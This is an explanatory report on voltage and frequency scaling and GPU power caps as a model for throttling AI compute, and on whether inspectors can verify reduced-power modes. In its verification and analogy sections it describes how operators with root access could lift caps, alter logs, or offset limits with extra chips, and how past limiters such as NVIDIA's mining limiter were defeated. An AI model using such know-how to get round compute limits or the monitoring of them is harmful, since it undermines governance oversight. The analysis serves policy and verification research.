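# Voltage and frequency scaling as a model for throttling AI systems, and whether reduced-power operation can be verified

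## How lowering voltage and clock speed saves power

Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) changes a chip's supply voltage and clock rate together while it runs, to trade speed for lower power use. Researchers proposed it in the 1990s for battery-powered computers, and it reached laptops in 2000. Manufacturers now build it into accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for AI models, such as data-centre GPUs. Because DVFS can slow a chip by varying amounts, it is the obvious model for a reduced mode, a declared state in which an AI system runs below its full computing rate.

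The operator is the company that runs the AI system's machines and declares their power mode. The inspector is the outside party that checks the declaration. The inspector has to find out whether the operator kept to the declared power and, separately, whether doing so limited how much computation the machines could do. Both answers depend on how a chip uses electricity.

### Switching power and static power

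A digital chip computes by charging and discharging very small capacitors: the gates of its transistors and the wires between them. Every charge and discharge turns a little electrical energy into heat, and the amount grows with the square of the voltage. Some current also leaks through transistors that are nominally off. Adding the two gives the standard formula for a chip's power:

P = αCV²f + P_static

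A chip's power in watts is P = αCV²f + P_static. The first term is the switching power, where C is the capacitance of the chip's circuits in farads, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock rate in cycles per second, and α, the activity factor, is the average share of the capacitance that the chip charges in one clock cycle. P_static, the static power, is what the chip draws whether or not anything switches. Le Sueur and Heiser (2011), in *Slow Down or Sleep?*, write it as the leakage current multiplied by the supply voltage.

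A chip's operating point is the voltage and clock rate at which it is running. Two programs can draw quite different amounts of power at the same operating point, because α depends on what the program does and the data it handles.

Slowing a chip's clock allows its voltage to be lowered too, because signals have more time to settle. Between one clock tick and the next, a signal has to pass through a chain of gates and settle. At a lower voltage the transistors pass less current, so each gate takes longer. Each voltage therefore has a maximum safe clock rate, above which the chip makes errors. *The Voltage and Frequency Relationship*, a set of course notes from the University of Cambridge, describes the relation as roughly linear over the working range. *Scheduling for Reduced CPU Energy* (Weiser, Welch and colleagues, 1994) gives an early example of a Motorola microcontroller rated at 6 MHz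 on a 5-volt supply, 4.5 MHz on 3.3 volts and 3 MHz on 2.2 volts.

Suppose a controller lowers a chip's clock to 70% of the full rate and its voltage to 85%, and the program stays the same. Switching power falls to 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 51% of its former value, but the chip still completes 70% as many operations per second. The energy used per arithmetic operation falls to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. It depends only on the square of the voltage because the clock rate cancels out when power is divided by operations per second. Work limited by arithmetic takes 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.43 times as long. Work that mostly waits for memory slows less, provided the memory keeps its own clock rate.

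Power use in real products comes close to what the formula predicts. Intel (2000) published figures for a laptop processor that drew 9.1 watts at 650 MHz and 1.6 volts, and 5.1 watts at 500 MHz and 1.35 volts. The lower setting used 56% of the power at 77% of the clock rate. The V²f term alone predicts 55% of the power.

Lowering the clock without the voltage is much less useful. A white paper from Intel's competitor AMD (2000) makes this visible, because it lists one processor's power at both the highest and the lowest clock rate for each of five voltages:

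| Supply voltage | Highest clock rate | Power at that rate | Power at 200 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 V | 500 MHz | 11.40 W | 5.80 W |
| 1.7 V | 450 MHz | 8.95 W | 4.90 W |
| 1.6 V | 400 MHz | 7.10 W | 4.20 W |
| 1.5 V | 350 MHz | 5.60 W | 3.70 W |
| 1.4 V | 300 MHz | 4.30 W | 2.95 W |

At 1.8 volts, slowing this chip from 500 to 200 MHz halves its power. But the chip then does only 40% as much work per second, so each clock cycle uses about 27% more energy than at 500 MHz. A throttle (any mechanism that makes a chip compute more slowly than it could) can therefore cut power while increasing the energy used per cycle. If the voltage is also lowered to 1.4 volts at 200 MHz, each cycle uses about 35% less energy than at full speed.

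### Where the saving runs out

Transistors stop switching reliably below a certain voltage. Once a chip reaches that floor, slowing it further reduces only f in the formula, and the switching energy of each operation stays the same. Processors have moved closer to the floor over time. *Dynamic Voltage and Frequency Scaling* (Le Sueur and Heiser, 2010) puts typical processor voltages at 5 volts in 1994 and 1.1 to 1.4 volts by 2010, against a floor of about 0.7 volts. Going from 1.4 to 0.7 volts divides the switching energy by four, while going from 5 to 0.7 volts divides it by about fifty.

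Leakage also reduces the saving, because a slower chip takes longer over each job and leaks the whole time. In the example above, suppose static power made up a fifth of the chip's full power and falls in proportion to the voltage. Total power then drops to about 58% and energy per operation to about 82%. If static power made up half of the total, energy per operation would drop only to 97%. If its share were above roughly 56%, the slower chip would use more energy on the same job than the fast one. This was a concern in 2010, when Le Sueur and Heiser wrote that leakage in the newest processors was matching or exceeding switching power.

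One study tested dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) on three AMD servers, from 2003, 2006 and 2009, measuring power at the mains supply. The test program spent most of its time waiting for memory, so lowering the clock speed should have slowed it very little, giving DVFS its best chance of saving energy. Lower clock speeds saved up to 34% of the energy on the two older servers but increased energy use on the newest, whether one, two or four copies of the program were running.

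Instead of running slowly, a server can finish its work quickly and then sleep. If the rest of the server draws as much power as the processor does at full speed, slowing the processor as in the example, with static power at a fifth, cuts the server's total draw by only about a fifth. The work also takes 1.43 times as long, so the slow run uses about 12% more energy than the fast one. Running fast saves energy overall if the server can then sleep at less than about 29% of its full draw. Dhiman, Pusukuri and Rosing reported in 2008 that on the system they measured, running at high speed and then entering a low-power state saved more energy than DVFS.

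The result depends, though, on whether idle energy is counted. The 2009 server drew 133 watts when idle, in a fairly shallow sleep. When Le Sueur and Heiser counted the energy the server drew after finishing the fast runs, the lowest clock rate used the least energy after all. Their follow-up paper, *Slow down or sleep, that is the question* (2011), concluded that no general rule holds and that one has to analyse the whole system together with its workload.

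In 2010 the two had also predicted that manufacturers would soon abandon DVFS in favour of better sleep modes, but manufacturers kept it. One likely reason is that DVFS was never used only to save energy. AMD wrote its 2000 white paper for makers of plugged-in equipment, who wanted to keep a processor under 3 watts so that it needed no fan. A lower operating point keeps a chip under a heat or power limit even when it doesn't reduce the total energy a job uses, and a power cap on an accelerator does the same.

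### How control moved from the operating system to the chip

Weiser and colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had the operating system choose the clock rate. Its scheduler, which shares out processor time among programs, could measure how much of that time went unused. The researchers recorded the everyday activity of Unix workstations and simulated what a variable clock would have saved. Their practical method set the speed based on how busy the processor had been over the last few tens of milliseconds. If it had been busy for more than 70% of that interval, the scheduler raised the clock by a fifth of full speed, and if it had been busy for less than half, the scheduler lowered it. With a 50-millisecond interval, this saved up to 50% of the processor's energy on a 5-volt chip that could go down to 3.3 volts, and up to 70% on one that could reach 2.2 volts. The simulation relied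 on favourable assumptions that an idle processor used no energy, that voltage fell exactly in step with the clock, and that changing speed took no time.

Products arrived six years later, three of them within about three months. Intel announced SpeedStep, which had just two operating points, on 18 January 2000. The laptop switched between them depending on whether it was plugged in, though users could also choose the faster setting on battery by clicking an icon.

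The next day a startup called Transmeta unveiled its Crusoe processors, the faster of which had a finer-grained system named LongRun. *Transmeta Breaks x86 Low-Power Barrier* (Halfhill, 2000) describes how the chip could run at 200 to 700 MHz and 1.1 to 1.6 volts. To speed up, it first raised the voltage in small steps and then raised the clock speed in a single jump. To slow down, it lowered the clock speed first and then the voltage, so the clock was never too fast for the voltage. Transmeta said that moving across the full range took at most 280 microseconds. The operating system was not involved. Crusoe chips ran ordinary PC programs through Transmeta's translation software, which sat beneath the operating system, and LongRun's software measured the load and adjusted the chip. Halfhill could not establish how it measured the load.

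AMD's version, PowerNow!, followed on 18 April. It offered voltage steps of 0.1 volts and up to seven clock rates, according to *AMD's K6 Family on the Move* (Krewell, 2000), but the first laptops with the new chips could not use it. Their makers had not had time to add the voltage controls to the motherboard or the matching support to the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. According to AMD's white paper that November, the operating system, a driver or the BIOS could change the voltage and clock rate. In automatic mode, software adjusted them as demand changed.

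A common standard came in the same year with version 2.0 of ACPI, the interface through which operating systems manage a computer's power. It let a processor list up to 16 "P-states", each a setting of speed and power, from which the operating system picked one. In 2011 a later version replaced the list with an abstract scale of performance levels, which gave the processor more freedom in how it delivered each level. With Intel's Speed Shift, which arrived with the Skylake processors in 2015, the operating system supplies a permitted range and a preference between speed and saving power, and the processor picks its own operating point within that range. AMD's processors made a similar move. *amd-pstate CPU Performance Scaling Driver* (Huang, 2021) documents a Linux driver that passes performance hints to the hardware, whereas the older driver switched among three P-states.

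AMD (2010) made power the target of control in graphics chips, the ancestors of today's accelerators, when it introduced PowerTune that December with its Radeon HD 6900 cards. PowerTune adjusted the card's power draw while it ran, and the clock rate became whatever the power allowed. At first the chip only estimated its power draw from how busy it was. TechPowerUp's *AMD Radeon R9 290X 4 GB Review* describes the 2013 version, which measured the current with sensors. A dedicated circuit in the chip monitored temperature, voltage, clock rate, current and fan speed, and could respond by lowering the clock rate or voltage or by speeding up the fan. According to the review, NVIDIA's cards measured the power of the whole card and AMD's measured only that of the graphics chip, so the same limit in watts covered different hardware.

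### How a data-centre accelerator keeps to a power cap

A power cap is a limit in watts that a chip's own controller enforces, usually by lowering the operating point. An administrator can set one on an NVIDIA GPU with `nvidia-smi -pl` followed by a number, which Dell's *PowerEdge* support page describes as the maximum wattage the GPU will use. Data centres cap power for ordinary commercial reasons. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), a study of how caps affect language models, notes that large cloud companies install less electrical supply than their machines could draw at once, and rely on caps to cut off the rare peaks.

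The study distinguishes two controls that are easy to confuse. An administrator can lock the clock of the GPU's computing cores at a chosen rate, while the memory stays at its normal rate. Alternatively, the administrator can set a power cap for the whole board and let the driver, NVIDIA's software for running the chip, choose the clock. The driver lowers the clock only as needed to keep the board within the cap, so a chip doing light work can run at its full default clock speed even under a cap that looks strict.

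The cap also limits only the GPUs, not the whole server. In tests of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) did not count the power used by the CPU or any other component outside the GPUs, and warned that a limit on the entire server would have given different results. Readings from any single GPU varied by less than 5%, but GPUs under the same cap differed noticeably from one another, so two chips of the same model may run at different speeds.

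Changing these settings requires root access, the unrestricted administrator's account on a machine. According to NVIDIA's *Device Commands* documentation, root access is needed even to change which restricted settings ordinary users can adjust. NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information* describes preset profiles for evening out a data centre's power draw on Blackwell and later generations, and only an administrator can activate one. According to Dell's page, clock and power settings reset between program runs unless the administrator has turned on what NVIDIA calls persistence mode, which also requires root access according to NVIDIA's manual.

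The same software reports the chip's telemetry, which includes readings of its power, clock speed and activity. An administrator can have the `nvidia-smi` tool write these readings to a file every five seconds by default, or at another interval. The software also reports why the GPU is running at its current clock speed. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists codes for an idle GPU, a clock speed that someone has set, a slowdown because of heat, "Software power cap activated", and no throttling. An inspector can learn more from these codes than from the cap setting, because they distinguish a cap that is limiting the chip from one that the workload never reaches. But the operator has root access to the machines, and can therefore set the cap, lift it and keep the log.

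## What the laptop and phone record predicts for imposed compute limits

Laptops, phones and servers have used DVFS for about a quarter of a century, and their history suggests five things about a limit on how fast an AI system may compute. Slower modes should be easy to add. Cutting power should reduce speed by a smaller percentage, but this advantage should shrink as the voltage nears its minimum. Control over the operating point is likely to keep moving into firmware, where outsiders can see less of it. Chips are likely to speed up to use whatever power they are allowed. Tests on recent accelerators provide evidence on all five.

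### Slower modes are cheap to add

Intel's first SpeedStep laptops had two operating points. Accelerators now accept almost any setting within a wide range. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, ran molecular simulations and a stress test on four NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, and list the settings each one supports:

| GPU | Core clock | Power cap |
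|---|---|---|
| A40 | 210–1,740 MHz | 100–300 W |
| A100 | 210–1,410 MHz | 100–400 W |
| H100 | 345–1,980 MHz | 350–700 W |
| H200 | 400–1,980 MHz | 400–700 W |

An operator can move a chip within these ranges with a one-line command, so creating five reduced modes would not require designing new circuits. The lower limits are less certain. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* describes tests on the same computing cluster in Erlangen that capped both the H100 and the H200 at 200 watts, well below the minimums in the table. An operator and an inspector would have to determine the lowest setting on the actual boards.

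The levels allow fine control over speed but only coarse control over which hardware they affect. On the newest server that Le Sueur and Heiser tested, each processor core could have its own clock rate, but all the cores shared one voltage, which had to be high enough for the fastest. An NVIDIA power cap likewise covers a whole board, so an operator who wants to cap one customer's model and not another's has to run them on separate GPUs.

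### Power falls faster than speed

The Erlangen tests included large matrix multiplications, which keep a GPU's arithmetic units busy. Between 500 and 700 watts, each extra 100 watts increased performance by only about 10%. Lowering the cap from 700 to 500 watts therefore cuts power by 29% but speed by only about 17%.

Work that mostly moves data can lose even less. In one test, the H100 kept its full memory speed under a 200-watt cap, less than a third of its rated power. The H200, whose faster memory needs more power, slowed down at caps of 300 watts and below.

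Language models show the same pattern. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which power caps reduced LLaMA-65B's energy use by 22–24% and its performance by 5–8%. In another experiment in the review, adjusting a GPU's clock speed to suit its workload improved energy efficiency by about 71% compared with running at the maximum speed, and reduced performance by 2–12%.

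The prediction carries over to AI systems. Reducing a laptop's power gave its owner longer battery life with little loss of performance, but the same effect makes a power cap less useful to a regulator who wants to slow an AI system. The cap slows the system by a smaller proportion than it cuts power, and it doesn't slow some work at all.

### The saving shrinks at low clock rates

Afzal and colleagues found that no single smooth curve fitted a GPU's power over its whole range of clock rates. They used two, which change over at a transition rate f_t:

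P(f) = W₀ + b₁f, when f is below f_t

P(f) = W₀ + a₁f + a₂(f − f_t)², when f is at or above f_t

P and f are again power and clock rate, and W₀ is the baseline power, mostly leakage. The other coefficients describe how steeply power rises, and all of them depend on the chip and the program. For most programs the two curves matched the measurements to within 1%. Below f_t, power rises linearly with clock rate, as the standard formula for chip power predicts once the voltage has stopped falling.

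The most efficient clock rate follows from these curves. If a program's speed rises in step with the clock, the work it does per joule is proportional to f ÷ P(f). Below f_t this ratio gets worse as the chip slows, because the same baseline power is spread over fewer operations. Above f_t, setting the derivative of the ratio to zero gives the best rate:

f* = √(f_t² + W₀/a₂)

Afzal and colleagues give a shorter approximation that omits f_t². In the full version, the best rate can't be below the transition, and a chip with a high baseline power should run faster. On the A100, one set of molecular simulations used the least energy at 990 MHz, or 70% of the chip's top clock rate. At slower settings, the jobs took longer and used more energy. The efficient range was narrower on the H100 and H200 than on the two older GPUs.

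Accelerators also have a limit that early laptop chips did not, because a power cap does not lower their memory's clock rate. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* reports that the H200's memory alone can draw about 220 watts. When the researchers capped the board at 200 watts and ran a memory test, the controller slowed the computing cores drastically, but the board still drew about 250 watts. An operator who had declared 200 watts in good faith would have exceeded that figure by about a quarter.

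Even an operator who intends to comply has reason to avoid very slow modes, because switching off some GPUs and running the rest near their most efficient clock rate would do the same work with less energy.

### Control moves into firmware

The chip, rather than the operating system, now chooses the operating point, and an accelerator's controller also divides the available power between cores and memory. Outsiders know little about how it does this. NVIDIA does not publish the memory's maximum power draw, so the Erlangen researchers had to work it out from repeated runs. They also found that one H200 consistently used about 10% more memory power than the others, which they could detect because they had many identical chips and could run any workload on them. An inspector with only a log from one machine could not tell such a chip from one whose settings the operator had changed.

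Some of the measurements an inspector would want already exist inside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, and notes that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But software reads these counters through firmware, and their designers built them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Of three designs for metering computation on the chip, Ansari rates these counters the weakest against a hostile operator. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper meters, and another four years to get them into wide use.

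The prediction holds, but it doesn't settle whether firmware helps or hinders enforcement. Firmware hides the controls from an inspector, but it could also stop the operator from changing them if the manufacturer agreed to lock them.

### Chips use the power they are allowed

Intel's Turbo Boost uses spare power to raise the clock speed of one processor core when the others are idle. A capped GPU similarly uses the power available to it to run faster. In the Erlangen tests, matrix multiplication used the full power allowance at every cap, and the power drawn by Afzal and colleagues' stress test rose steadily with the limit.

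Ordinary programs were less consistent. On the H100 and H200, 5 of the 11 simulations run with the AMBER software stayed below the power limit even at default settings. An image-recognition model reached the full 700 watts on the H200 but not quite on the H100. Power also depended on the data, changing by up to 100 watts when the matrices were filled with random numbers instead of constants.

A chip uses its full power allowance only when the program is demanding enough. On a laptop the rest goes unused, which suits the owner. In a data centre the operator can add more work to the same machines until they reach the limit, which the laptop record doesn't show.

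### The laptop's owner wanted the limit

The owner of a SpeedStep laptop accepted a slower processor to get longer battery life, and nobody had reason to object if the owner switched back to full speed. So engineers did not have to design these systems to stop users from overriding the slowdown.

An operator under a compute limit loses output, may get nothing in return, and can lift the limit because it administers the machines. Voluntary power saving therefore does not show how long an imposed limit would last. Limits that users did not choose are better evidence.

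### Apple's slowed iPhones

By late 2016, some iPhone 6s phones were shutting down with 30% of their charge left because worn batteries could not always supply the power the processor needed at full speed. In January 2017, Apple addressed this with the iOS 10.2.1 update, which limited the processor's performance on phones with worn batteries. Apple did not tell owners about the limit, and Digital Trends reported that they could not turn it off or go back to the earlier software.

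The limit stayed hidden for most of a year. *iPhone Performances and their Batteries* (Poole, 2018), a presentation to a committee of Canada's parliament, gives the timeline. In September 2017, users of Geekbench, a speed-testing app, complained that their phones were slow, but the app's developers could not reproduce the problem. In December, someone posted on Reddit that a new battery had restored a phone's speed.

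Geekbench (2017) then compared owners' uploaded scores across previous versions of iOS, leaving out phones in low-power mode. The comparison drew on about 120,000 results, according to Poole. On iOS 10.2.0, scores for the iPhone 6s formed a single peak. On 10.2.1, four smaller peaks also appeared at lower scores. The iPhone 7 showed no such change until iOS 11.2.0. We would expect separate peaks if the software held phones at a few fixed speeds. Gray (2017) reported in *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone* that Apple confirmed the slowdown on 20 December, two days after Geekbench's analysis appeared.

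Outsiders detected the slowdown in phones because they had test scores from thousands of identical phones, including scores from before the change, and the owners had no reason to fake them. A data centre also has many identical chips, but its operator runs the tests and could run them only on chips it had slowed down.

Apple's failure to tell iPhone owners about the throttling led to fines and a settlement. Italy fined the company €10 million in 2018. France fined it €25 million in 2020 for this failure, DW reported. In November 2020, Apple agreed to pay $113 million to settle claims by California and 33 other states, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020).

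### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA announced its limit publicly, and users tried to remove it. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards in early 2021, and the company wanted more cards to go to gamers. According to *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), the driver for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect the mining algorithm of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed, while other programs would run normally. An NVIDIA spokesman quoted in TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter* said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

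The mining limiter on NVIDIA's RTX 3060 held for less than three weeks. The card went on sale on 25 February, and by 16 March NVIDIA had mistakenly released a developer driver that lacked part of the limiter (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Two hardware news sites discovered the omission by running the driver and measuring the mining speed. The cards accepted the driver because it carried NVIDIA's genuine signature. NVIDIA withdrew it but could not recall the copies people already had.

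Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted card at about $5 a day, so miners had good reason to keep trying to defeat the limiter. Programmers outside NVIDIA first got restricted cards to 70% of their full speed. After about a year they reached 100% on at least one model, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. By May 2022 they had partly or fully defeated all three versions of the limiter (Harmer 2022, *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*). NVIDIA later removed the limiter from its drivers, probably because Ethereum was moving away from mining.

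A limit on an AI system's clock or power would be simpler than the mining limiter in one respect, because it would not have to recognise a particular kind of program, but secrecy would be a greater problem. The public learned that the mining limiter had failed because the people who defeated it wanted miners to use their software, whereas an operator that defeated a limit on its own machines would have a strong reason to hide it.

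### Chips under US export rules

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. NVIDIA responded with slower versions for the Chinese market. One was the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. It met the rules for about a year, until the government rewrote them in October 2023 to cover it.

The current policy dates from January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, as the law firm Fenwick explains, but officials now review applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that to qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and "total processing performance" below 21,000, as NVIDIA's H200 does. Total processing performance is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second,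 multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on.

The new policy makes it hard to license cut-down chips. Officials grant licences only for products readily available in the United States, which in effect excludes versions made only for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. An independent laboratory in the United States must also verify each product's performance and security, says the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

 

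A laboratory can check such a threshold once, before the chip ships, because it applies to the chip's maximum performance. The operator can take a chip out of a reduced mode after the test, so the same check would not show how the chip is running later.

Even a threshold that every chip meets does not limit the total computation a buyer can get. Ansari points out that export controls assume someone can check how buyers use the chips, detect shipments diverted through other countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide no way to do any of this.

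A Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading NVIDIA chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The US government did not act on this gap until November 2026. Its new rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

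Testing the speed of openly sold chips cannot reveal which chips were diverted or rented. That evidence comes from investigations, which depend on the authorities' willingness to pursue them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that when the rule took effect on 19 November, members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an inquiry into diverted chips. The same month, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. NVIDIA has since stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

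### Where the analogy is strong and where it is weak

The analogy with laptops works well for engineering because the same physics governs laptop chips and AI chips. An operator can add slower modes at little cost, will usually lose a smaller share of speed than of power, and will save little or nothing at the lowest settings. Demanding programs will use all the power a cap allows. The analogy mainly needs correcting for memory, which keeps drawing power when the cores slow down and can push a chip past a very low cap.

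Laptops and phones are a weak guide to whether operators would comply with imposed compute limits. Control of voltage and frequency has moved into firmware, but how that affects a limit depends on who controls the firmware and what they want. Apple's limit held because owners could not change it and, for months, did not know about it. NVIDIA's limit also had technical protection, but it failed first because of the company's own mistake and then because people who profited from removing it found ways to do so. Similarly, a data centre's operator decides whether its spare power stays unused.

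An AI operator is in some ways better placed than the miners were to escape a limit, since it runs the machines, employs engineers and controls who may test the hardware. It also has more to lose, because regulators can fine a large, known company, as they fined Apple, whereas miners were numerous and mostly anonymous. But someone has to detect the breach before regulators can impose a fine, and the owners and reviewers who exposed the earlier cases had physical access to the hardware.

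## Deciding what a reduced mode should limit

A rule has to state what it limits before an inspector can look for a breach. It could limit power, operations per second, total operations over a period, or what the AI system can do. Each of the first three can fall without the next one falling, so a limit in watts may not reduce the danger it was imposed to address.

### Four quantities that move separately

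| Quantity | Unit | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Watts | Each GPU draws at most 500 watts |
| Computing rate | Operations per second (FLOP/s) | A site performs at most 10¹⁹ operations per second |
| Total computation | Operations (FLOP) | No training run uses more than 10²⁴ operations |
| Capability | Scores on agreed tests | No new model scores above a set level |

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication on the kind of number that AI models use. A rule that sets a limit in FLOP/s (FLOPs per second) has to specify the number format, because many accelerators can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

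Power can fall while the computing rate stays the same. Going by the matrix multiplications in the Erlangen tests, six GPUs capped at 500 watts do almost the same work per second as five at 700 watts, while drawing 14% less power. Newer chips also do more work for the same power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that pace, an operator that keeps replacing its chips can make up for a halved power limit in about 18 months.

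Lowering the rate of computation doesn't reduce the total if the hardware runs for proportionally longer. A GPU that works at full speed for 12 hours a day can do the same work at half speed in 24. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, two of which strictly limit both the rate and the total. Miotti and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations and processing speeds above 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that speed, a computer would take about three years to reach the limit on the total. Aguirre's proposal sets the same total but allows ten times the speed, so a computer could reach it in about 116 days.

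A limit on total operations therefore needs a counter as well as a slower clock. Ansari describes a proposal for tamper-proof chips that would count their operations and halt at a set number, but notes that no such on-chip mechanism has a working prototype.

Total computation can fall while capability stays the same or rises. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². They expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the upper threshold more capable over time, perhaps much more, so their draft would also restrict some AI research. It would leave existing models in use, including some that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, such as DeepSeek-R1, released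 in January 2025, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴.

### The same answers, only later

A language model's answer depends on its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt, and some random choices made during generation, but not on the chip's clock rate. If an answer requires N operations and the chip performs r per second, the answer takes N ÷ r seconds. Halving r doubles the time without changing N or the answer.

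The main objection to throttling as a way of making AI safer is that a slowed system can still do everything it could do before. A throttle therefore limits capability only where speed matters. Speed matters when a result is useless after a deadline. It also matters when many copies have to run at once, since a fixed set of chips at half speed can run only about half as many copies at the old pace. Cost can matter as well, because each answer takes twice as many chip-hours at half speed, so a user with a fixed budget gets about half as many answers.

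Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, reply by treating capability as proportional to both the quality of a model's output and its throughput, the amount of text it produces per unit of time. A user of throttled hardware can keep the same model and wait much longer, which slows any threat and gives others time to investigate. The user can also maintain the original speed by switching to a weaker model, which Ma and Forzani regard as the intended effect because it makes the threat smaller.

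Part of this disagreement is about the word "capability", but the reply also depends on the factual claim that the user has to accept one loss or the other. This is true if the user cannot get more chips, but the user can still choose whichever loss matters less. An attacker with weeks to spare will wait, and one in a hurry with an easy task will use a smaller model, so the throttle hinders only attackers who need both speed and the best model. The user can also compromise by keeping the same model but letting it reason for less time before answering, which can reduce quality somewhat on hard problems and almost not at all on easy ones.

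Ma and Forzani simulated the arithmetic of three language models on an NVIDIA A100 and recorded how much longer it took when they restricted parts of the chip's memory system. They did not test which tasks a slowed model would fail, but their results show that "half speed" can be ambiguous. One restriction slowed prefill, in which a model reads its prompt, by 80%, but slowed decode, in which it writes the answer, by only 3%. A rule that limits the computing rate would have to cover both phases, or an operator could slow the one that matters less to its customers.

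### What half speed does in practice

A chatbot that takes ten seconds to answer a question at full speed takes twenty at half speed, and the user may hardly notice. If the answer itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, the throttle offers no protection. To stretch the ten-second answer to an hour, the operator would have to cut the chip's speed to 1/360 of normal, which would make the service useless for everyone else.

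Defending a computer network during an attack is different, because the two sides are racing. Suppose the defender's AI system needs 20 minutes to find and isolate a compromised machine, and the attacker's needs 30 minutes to copy the files it wants. Halving only the attacker's speed gives the defender 60 minutes, while halving only the defender's means it needs 40 minutes and loses. If a rule slows both, the defender still finishes first, in 40 minutes against 60, and the human staff on both sides gain time relative to the machines. The throttle does have an effect here, but whether it helps depends on whose chips it covers. An operator that complies could leave its customers worse defended against an attacker whose hardware is outside the rule.

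Large teams of AI agents fall somewhere in between. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). At half speed, the same run would take 176 hours if computation took up all of the time. If the agents spent a quarter of the original 88 hours waiting for something the throttle does not slow, such as other software, the run would take 154 hours. In both cases they would still find the proof. To finish in 88 hours at half speed, OpenAI would have had to do about half as much computation, by running fewer agents or a model that needs less computation, and the search might have failed. A few days' delay matters little for a mathematical proof, but if the agents were doing something harmful,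 it might give someone enough time to notice and stop them.

An operator can also cancel the slowdown by adding chips. At half speed, it needs twice as many. This works well for 10,000 agents, whose work divides easily among machines, but less well for one agent thinking through a long problem, because each step depends on the one before. Extra chips are also expensive. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 of NVIDIA's H100s. At that price, an operator that had slowed 10,000 H100s to half speed would have to spend around $310 million to restore its total rate. Large AI companies can afford that, and they buy new chips anyway. The rule therefore has to limit the combined rate of all the operator's machines, including any it rents, and not just the rate of each chip.

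### How long a fixed limit lasts

Even if the operator adds no chips, a fixed limit weakens as AI models become more efficient. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the pace by tracking the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

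Assume that the computation needed for a given score falls as fast as the cost. A system held to a fraction s of its full computing rate then regains its original output, at the same level of quality, after t years:

t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. For a halving at the average pace, t is ln 2 ÷ ln 13, or 0.27 years, which is just over three months. The pace varies, though. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. The same formula gives these results:

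| Computing rate allowed | Offset at 75-fold a year | Offset at 13-fold a year | Offset at 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 months | 1.7 months | 2.8 months |
| 50% | 1.9 months | 3.2 months | 5.4 months |
| 10% | 6.4 months | 10.8 months | 17.9 months |

A limit on the newest abilities would therefore wear off soonest, and those are the ones that regulators are most likely to worry about.

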